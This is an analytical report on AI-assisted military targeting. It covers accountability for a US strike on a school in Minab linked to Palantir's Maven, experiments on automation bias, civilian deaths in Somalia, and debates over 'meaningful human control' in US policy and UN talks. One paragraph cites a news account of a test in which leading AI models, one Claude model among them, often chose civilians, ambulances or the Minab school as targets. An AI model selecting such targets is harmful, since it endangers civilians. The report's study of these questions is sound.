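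Nobody has shown that the company knew how officers were using the software. Former senior military officials now work for the company, and some of them keep the software running from inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. They were well placed to hear how officers used it, which is a reason to question them but doesn't prove that the company knew. The Pentagon bears at least as much responsibility, because it trained the officers and decided which checks people could skip.

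Palantir added checks to Maven after the strike, which shows that such a feature was possible but not that the company had promised it earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making repairs. A lawsuit would also have to overcome the protections that American law gives military contractors. The most useful demand to make of Palantir would be a public account of what Maven displayed about the Minab site and the instructions in its training materials.

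### The state

State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. The analyst, the agency and the commander all acted for the United States, so it does not matter which of them was at fault.

The mission's findings do not bind any government, and the United States has not accepted that it owes reparation. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, but declined to say more, citing the continuing investigation. That denial concerns intent, which is relevant to some crimes, but the official did not address verification. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and American diplomats in Geneva did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times.

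Accounts of the inquiry do not mention any disciplinary action or any payment to the families. Amnesty International UK has called for published findings, prosecutions where the evidence is sufficient, and full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The Pentagon could offer the families money before it finishes its search for individual faults. It could also do so without admitting legal liability, as it did when it paid for the embassy in Belgrade and for the passengers of Iran Air 655.

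The United States made both payments under pressure that is mostly absent now. China was a major power with damaged American buildings on its territory, and Iran had taken the airliner case to the International Court of Justice, relying mainly on aviation treaties that gave the court jurisdiction. No comparable treaty obviously covers an attack on a school. The families' best chance may be a voluntary payment from the US government, though its president has said that nobody will ever know what happened.

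## Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

People at Centcom reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Psychologists call this kind of reliance on software automation bias. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission), as when a Patriot crew fires because its screen wrongly shows a missile. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission), as when an officer doesn't check an old entry because no warning appeared beside it.

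People also reject correct machine advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Vincennes as an example, writing that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner. That overstates what Aegis did, since it recorded the plane's climb and radio code but did not establish that the plane was an airliner. But the crew did disregard correct altitude data, so training them simply to distrust their screens would not have helped.

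### Nine thousand people identify aeroplanes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aeroplane was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

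In eight of the nine conditions, participants then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. In fact, the researchers had decided at random whether the advice would be right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it contradicted them in about half of those rounds, regardless of their skill. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answer in nearly 46 per cent of disagreements.

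Participants' willingness to defer to an AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Skill at the task also mattered, since people who got every practice round right followed the AI less often than those who got every one wrong.

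Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by following advice that is right half the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people defer than of how much harm deferring does.

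### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people random advice on a task they could already do fairly well. Participants in a simulated drone war were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

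The first experiment used either a life-size robot or a projection of one, mostly to test whether physical presence increased trust, which it did not. The second ran online with three virtual robots.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
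| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's disagreement was unrelated to whether the participant was right, so giving way reduced accuracy most for people who were good at the task. Someone whose first answers were right 72 per cent of the time and who always gave way would have been right in only 28 per cent of the disagreements.

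These rates count only trials in which the robot disagreed, which makes them look much higher than the 23 per cent in the aircraft experiment. Over all trials, including those in which the robot agreed, Holbrook's participants changed their identification about 30 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 35 per cent in the second.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they never learned how often it was right. In the second experiment they still rated it better at the task than themselves. Those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer, with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept their answer. If you are half sure and think your partner is more competent, it is reasonable to follow your partner. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. They deferred almost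 as much to a robot that only displayed its answer in a text box as to one with a face and gestures.

### West Point cadets

Most of the people in these experiments were civilians, and soldiers may behave differently. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. (These are estimates adjusted for differences such as age and sex. The raw figures are 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but they include rounds in which the advice was right.)

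The result qualifies the earlier findings, since future officers seem to be misled about half as often as civilians, but the reason is less clear. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions in war, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they do not claim to have proved it. The academy also selects its students. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement, but the difference in how often the two groups were misled remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

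The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. The 702 civilians would have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI would have contradicted them in only about half of those, yet the analysis includes 1,592 rounds. It therefore seems to treat people as rejecting the AI's advice even when they kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed. The same way of counting would make automation bias look rarer than it was, because it would include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to its answer.

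*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a person. Participants often questioned the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot's advice blindly. People's accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of what influenced them, but people may well be more wary of a machine's moral advice than of its identification of objects. Wariness about moral advice would have been little help at Minab, where the mistake was about what a building was.

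### Why these results may not carry over to stale data

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military targeting. Real stakes might make people more careful, while fatigue and pressure from superiors might make them less so. Participants in the aircraft test had seven or ten seconds for their first answer, less than the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues believe that report was probably incorrect.

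The advice was also wrong far more often than a working military system would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the last example of seven-year-old records, about 966 of 1,000 entries were still correct. An officer checking that list would have very little practice at finding wrong entries, and might be easier to mislead than someone whose adviser is wrong half the time.

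The largest difference is that participants in the easier aircraft rounds and the drone experiments had their own evidence and only needed to trust it to catch the error. In the aircraft rounds they had the picture in front of them, and in the drone experiments they had just seen the symbol. An officer who reads "Guard facility" sees nothing on the screen that conflicts with the label, and so has to suspect an error and look for a newer source.

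That failure is closer to an error of omission, which the cadet study could not measure because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A better test for stale data would give people records that were correct when written, put a recent photograph one click away, and count how many opened it without a warning. None of these experiments did that, so their error rates should not be used to estimate how often a targeting officer would fail to notice a school.

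### Three reviewers and one old record

Commanders often answer worries about software by pointing to the number of people who review a target. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of errors, and that whether one misses an error has no bearing on whether the others do. The share that gets past all three is:

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

The calculation depends on the reviewers being independent. If the second and third look less carefully because a colleague has already approved the target, they might each miss 60 per cent of the errors that reach them (all these figures are invented). Then 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 7.2 per cent, of errors would get through, nine times as many as with independent reviewers.

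A shared record is worse still, because if it omits the decisive fact, such as the school's opening, careful reading won't reveal the error and all three people may miss it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 errors are visible in the record, for example because the coordinates don't match the description, and the other 200 can be found only by checking other sources.

| Who checks | Visible errors missed | Hidden errors missed | Total missed |
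|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers reading the record | 6 | 200 | 206 |
| Four independent reviewers reading the record | 1 | 200 | 201 |
| Three reviewers reading the record, and a fourth with a recent photograph who independently misses 20 per cent of both kinds | 1 | 40 | 41 |

The fourth reviewer, who is equally careful in both cases, catches about five more errors with only the record and about 165 more with the photograph. An organisation that has already had three people read the entry should therefore spend its next hour on a new source.

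### Evidence for four kinds of check

A simple remedy is to display the age and source of each record beside the target. The experiments did not test this, but they did test labels describing how reliable an adviser was. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled well-tested as for one labelled still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between them. So trained people pay attention to such labels. But the adviser labelled well-tested was wrong just as often, and a reassuring label on a stale record could mislead people in the same way. A date is less likely to mislead them because it is a plain fact.

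Displaying an entry's date may still make no difference, because people can ignore it. CNN reported that warnings were disregarded in the Iran campaign. A date label would be more effective if the software also blocked old entries from being passed on until someone had attached recent evidence.

Requiring people to compare a machine's output with a second source has somewhat better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly for people who know little about AI. A photograph of a building may therefore be more useful than the software's written explanation of why it ranked the building highly.

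A second AI model is not necessarily an independent check. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, an Azerbaijani news report, describes a November 2026 test by the American company Vals AI in which leading models chose targets from drone and satellite images. The models often picked civilians, ambulances or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the Minab school 70 per cent of the time. Vals AI tested the models on choosing targets, and a model instructed to look for schools might do better. Until someone measures that, planners have no good reason to count a model as an independent reviewer.

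Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments all made their own judgement before they saw the machine's recommendation, and many still deferred to it. Judging first therefore does not prevent automation bias, though it may reduce it. These experiments cannot show whether it does, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think for themselves did reduce overreliance on AI. Planning meals is very different from choosing targets, but the mechanism could be similar.

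People may also bring the machine's errors into their first judgement. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. An analyst who has used the same software for a year may not have an independent view to record. An initial judgement is probably most useful when it is based on different evidence from the machine's, and when a disagreement leads to a new check instead of a request to reconsider.

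Less direct evidence supports the use of teams assigned to object. The experiments tested people one at a time, so they could not show whether a colleague whose job is to argue would have stopped anyone from giving way. The case for such teams comes mainly from strikes in which nobody challenged the first assumption, as in Kabul, and nobody can rerun those strikes with an objector present. The reviewer example suggests that a team would need information the other reviewers don't have. If it reads the same record, it is only a fourth reviewer, however much it argues. It also has to choose its objections, because commanders will soon stop listening to a team that objects to every target.

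### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Experiments cannot show whether AI has made real strikes more or less accurate. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) attempts a before-and-after comparison using records from Airwars, which also published the study. It covers the two years before and the two years after US special forces in Somalia received Project Maven's computer vision, which marks possible people and vehicles in drone video. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

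| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size fairly often.

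The counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries bomb Somalia, so a broad count may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the minimum of 91 that an earlier Airwars tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives for the whole campaign since 2007. The Airwars minimum counts deaths that the US had confirmed or that Airwars considered fairly well reported, so the study presumably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has revised its records. The US military had confirmed just five deaths, so its figures are not a useful alternative.

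The comparison is also difficult because the rules changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that American forces be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The study acknowledges all of this.

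These changes could explain the whole increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as a strike that killed three civilian men on 12 November 2017, before Maven was in use there. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 under President Biden. The military still used Maven under Biden. Airwars notes that in early 2024 an American official said it had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Policy evidently has a large effect on the number of strikes, whatever software the military uses.

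One of the best-documented strikes of the later period, on 1 April 2018, killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, who had accepted a lift from some men (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that a secret military inquiry cleared the targeting team, although it blamed faulty intelligence and rushed targeting, and the team's members considered themselves inexperienced. Haste and inexperience could raise the number of deaths per strike with or without AI.

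Maven may still have contributed to the deaths. It was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes, and dividing deaths by strikes would hide that effect. Its early models were also poor at detecting objects. Manson's book puts their accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent, though these figures may not apply to Somalia, because the first models were trained on footage from there.

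Even a correct detection can lead to a bad attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected the vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat.

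The study therefore supports only the conclusion that there is no public evidence that Maven made strikes safer. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its published reply contains no figures. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, from the same months and under the same rules, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. They would also need to know how many of Maven's detections people rejected, and how many of those rejections were right.

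## Meaningful human control: the idea and the rules

Participants in the drone experiments decided on every attack themselves, and many still let a robot's random advice change their minds. Under a rule that only requires a person to approve each attack, all of them would have counted as being in control. Since 2013 campaigners, philosophers and diplomats have looked for a stricter rule, which they usually call "meaningful human control". Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years.

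### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In April 2013 it published a paper on the British government's policy that weapons would always remain under human control. The group argued that this policy meant little until the government explained what the control would consist of, and proposed a legal requirement of meaningful human control over each individual attack.

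Its papers that year set out three requirements. People who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information, including what surrounds the target and why it was proposed. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

Richard Moyes, one of the group's directors, developed the idea in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks. He started from two premises he expected most people to accept. A machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without really understanding the situation, does not have control in any serious sense. He then proposed four elements, which the invented warehouse from the start of this report can illustrate.

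| Element | What it would mean at the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | The missile goes where the crew sends it, and the crew knows how it gets there |
| Accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context | The commander knows whether the building holds shells or a clinic |
| Timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene | The commander has time to think and can still cancel |
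| Accountability to a certain standard | Somebody has to answer for the result |

If a record is stale, the second element is not met, even if the other three fully are. Moyes was writing about autonomous weapons, but his wording applies equally to a person who picks a building from a database.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of mostly academics, had set a higher standard in 2014. It held that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to notice any change since the attack was planned. Few commanders in any war have had that level of awareness. The standard also requires the commander to think actively about the target, with enough time to do so, and to be able to stop the attack quickly.

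### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out a theory of what the phrase means. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza held that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is, in the right sense, their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to systems made up of machines, people and organisations, and proposed two conditions for meaningful human control.

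Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack artillery lorries on the road into the river town. The enemy uses one lorry, marked with a red cross, as an ambulance, so the commander has a strong reason to spare it. The drone tracks that reason only if it would hold its fire, whether because its software recognises the cross or because an operator is watching and can intervene. If it would attack any lorry of that shape, it fails the tracking condition, even on a day when no ambulance is present.

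Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers know that the software misses red crosses in heavy rain, but the manual does not mention it. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack without knowing about this weakness, and the engineers have no idea where or when anyone will fly the drone, so nobody clearly meets the condition. A commander who had read a warning about rain and flown the drone anyway would meet it. Tracing therefore ensures that somebody can answer for a bad decision, but does not prevent one.

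Operating a weapon directly is therefore neither enough for meaningful human control nor always necessary. An operator who steers a missile by joystick towards a grey blob, and would fire at any grey blob, fails the tracking condition. A drone that nobody is steering could meet that condition if it reliably spared everything its users had reason to spare.

The theory needs some outside standard, such as the law of war, to determine which reasons are "relevant". A weapon that faithfully served a commander who wanted to terrorise the town would be responding to the wrong reasons, but the theory alone cannot explain why. The theory also sets no threshold for responsiveness. No machine or staff officer responds to every relevant fact, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

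### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the phrase is vague. Two governments could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control, and one could take it to mean that a person must approve each shot while the other took it to mean that a person must switch the weapon on. Moyes accepted that the term was broad and thought this was useful at the start of a negotiation, because states could agree on the principle and then argue about its content. The law of war already relies on vague words like "feasible" and "excessive", but military manuals and court judgments have interpreted those words for decades, and there is no similar record for "meaningful".

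In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz, who later ran the aircraft-recognition experiment, and Paul Scharre recommended testing any definition of meaningful human control on weapons that armed forces already use. Artillery crews have long fired at places they could not see, without knowing who would be there when the shells landed. A definition that implies these crews lacked meaningful control is an objection to most of modern warfare and has little to do with autonomy in particular. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a more modest version, in which operators should make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the situation. Designers should also test the weapon, and armed forces should train its users, so that they can control it effectively.

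The comparison helps rule out definitions that only a perfectly informed commander could meet. But it depends on people controlling existing weapons well enough, and the Vincennes and Patriot incidents give reason to doubt that they do. Mistakes can also spread further with some weapons than with others. A badly aimed shell lands in one place within a minute or so, while a drone searching a district for six hours might repeat its mistake on every lorry it finds.

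Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces plan strikes, thought the debate about human control focused on the wrong stage of an attack. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes F-16 pilots who drop guided bombs on coordinates that others have chosen. The pilots may never see the target, and could not judge its military value from the cockpit if they did. Analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders have each settled part of the attack beforehand. So whether the last person in the sequence has meaningful control is a poor test of human control over a jet's attack, and probably over an autonomous weapon's too.

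Ekelhof's description fits every planned strike in the earlier sections, but control shared among many people may still be inadequate. Before the Belgrade bombing, several offices reviewed the target, but none was responsible for asking how the CIA had located the building. Control spread across a process can leave a gap that no participant can see. Ekelhof's point is therefore best taken as advice about where to look for control. The tracking condition can be used in line with that advice because it applies to the whole arrangement of people and equipment.

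### A commander who approves every strike from a false record

Suppose a commander takes an hour over every strike. He reads the file, talks to a lawyer and signs the order himself, with no software recommendations and no one hurrying him. The file lists the target as an ammunition warehouse, but the building is now a clinic. Whether he is in control depends on the definition of meaningful human control.

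| Definition | Is he in control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Yes | He approved it |
| Moyes's four elements | No | His information about the context was inaccurate |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | No | He did not know what had changed at the target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably, if nothing gave him cause for doubt | He decided consciously, on what he knew |
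| Ekelhof's shared control | It depends on his staff | Someone else may have had the job of checking the building |
| Tracking | No | He would have approved the strike whether the building held shells or patients |
| Tracing | Possibly | He may have understood that old records can be wrong and accepted responsibility |

Moyes's wording has the odd result that control seems to depend on luck. A second commander might behave in exactly the same way as the first but have a file that happens to be correct. He can then satisfy all four elements because his information is accurate, although he did no more than the first commander to find out whether it was.

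The tracking condition avoids this. Neither commander is in control with respect to the building's use, because each would have signed the same order if that use had been different. In the earlier example of 1,000 seven-year-old entries, about 966 were still correct. An officer who approved all 1,000 without fresh evidence would have had no more control over the strikes on those 966 military sites than over the other 34.

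He could make his decisions respond to some changes in a target's use by looking at a recent photograph. If the photograph would reveal nine changes in ten (an invented rate), his decisions would respond to those nine. That is still imperfect, and it doesn't settle how many photographs, calls and visits are enough. The existing legal standard is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

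The commander can have done everything an officer normally does and still have lacked control, and saying so is not the same as blaming him. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has lost control of the car but may have done nothing wrong. Whether anyone deserves blame in such cases is part of the dispute over the "responsibility gap".

The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab apparently had the formal power to decide, but the label they had for the target was old. A rule guaranteeing them a recent picture of the target would probably have made a difference, while one guaranteeing them only the power to decide would not.

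### The American standard

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original, and Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that handled the revision, so the directive unsurprisingly resembles their modest version of the idea more than Moyes's. OpenAI still cited the January 2023 text in the contract terms it published at the end of February 2026, after agreeing to supply the Pentagon with AI.

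In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, and can differ between functions of the same weapon. Such judgement does not require manual control, but people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who chooses a drone's search area, its time limit and the type of vehicle it may attack could therefore exercise enough judgement without seeing any of the vehicles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief.

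Most of its requirements apply before anyone uses the weapon. Developers must test hardware and software rigorously and show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status. If machine learning or an update changes how the weapon operates, developers must retest it.

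Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. The directive exempts from it human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. That description largely fits Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes. They would still have to pass the tests, but tests help only if somebody acts on the results, as the Patriot's misclassification fault showed.

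The directive protects much less against bad target data because it covers weapon systems, and a program that prepares target lists on computers at headquarters isn't one. Maven could therefore rank 1,000 buildings without the senior review that an autonomous drone would need to attack one lorry. The law of war and other Pentagon policies on AI apply to such software, but they do not require the same two-stage approval.

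A cruise missile sent to chosen coordinates counts at most as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. The testing rules do apply to them, but a test that confirms the missile reaches its coordinates can't establish who will be in the building.

### What the UN expert group agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch.

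It adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the adoption in the early hours of 5 September. The dates may differ because the chair had recommended stopping the clock, an old diplomatic practice for finishing on time.

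By December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had dropped the word "meaningful" from its draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers instead to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week the phrase became "control and human judgment". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

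Delegates spent a surprising amount of time on the change of word order. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records the arguments. Israel said the old order strongly suggested that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human controls are only part of a wider set of controls, which includes limits on the equipment. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is described as human, a reader could conclude that a machine might control itself. Norway called the new order a major concession.

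A more important disagreement was over what people must be able to do after making their judgement. The chair proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that a state could satisfy this by making a determination in good faith, however little power it then had to restrain the weapon. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Norway wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement, including when changing circumstances call for a new assessment.

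Singapore doubted that such a rule was workable in air defence, where people may have only seconds. Norway answered that nobody was asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. This seems right, and it matters when information was true when checked but may have changed since. When a target in Gaza left a house hours before the bomb fell, a lawful determination made that evening would have done little to protect the families still inside.

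According to the chair, the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch says states narrowed the legal scope to the law of war alone. The chair's wording is broader, and Norway had said it understood similar American wording to include human rights law where that law applies in war. The chair and Human Rights Watch may be reading the same compromise differently.

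Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) listed four measures in the draft before the final cuts: a responsible chain of command, limits on where, when and what the weapon may attack, a ban on changing the target or mission without a human decision, and the ability to switch the weapon off. Human Rights Watch wanted states to keep all four. Israel saw them as tools that states might use in some circumstances, while the Red Cross considered all four necessary.

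### Information and accountability in the agreed elements

The group agreed to less on information than earlier drafts had contained. The December draft would have had states ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. When presenting a new draft on 3 September, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now required only that people *can* understand the weapon. This explanation is in another transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A state might satisfy the new wording by providing a clear manual, even if nobody in the unit had read it.

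Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Removing traceability would make it harder to find out afterwards why a weapon selected its target.

According to Israel's delegate, the United States also suggested that people should weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time. Such a clause would protect a commander from being judged by facts that emerged only after the attack, which is fair. It is less satisfactory when applied to a state that could have made better information available, because an armed force that leaves its databases unconnected would limit what its commanders could reasonably know.

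To deal more directly with changes in a target's use, the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians, but a tank's use seldom changes in this way. The July 2026 draft omitted the restriction, which earlier drafts had contained. The proposal would remove much of the danger of stale data for autonomous weapons, but it would also rule out their use against warehouses, bridges and ordinary lorries, which armies often want to attack.

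The elements also include measures on responsibility and accountability, which in the December draft stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine and that states must ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command. They also called for understandable controls, training, and ways to investigate and report incidents. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the provisions on controls and training, because the coalition regards users' working understanding of a weapon as a key part of meaningful human control. The same draft called on states to reduce automation bias as far as possible, but did not specify how.

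The legal force of all this is doubtful. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the chair explained that the text covers weapons that can find, select and attack targets by themselves. The chair distinguished a class of targets, within which the weapon makes its own choices, from a specific group that planners have chosen, such as one particular formation. This implies that the text does not cover a missile sent to one chosen building, or the software that helped someone choose that building. Of the cases in the earlier sections, the automatic modes of air-defence systems come closest to being covered.

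### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a Review Conference every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) records that at the previous one, they could not agree to negotiate new rules and gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals. Supporters of a treaty came to the conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 with an agreed text and more votes. By September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of the membership.

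Most of these states want a two-part treaty, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes it. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and require meaningful human control over all others. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

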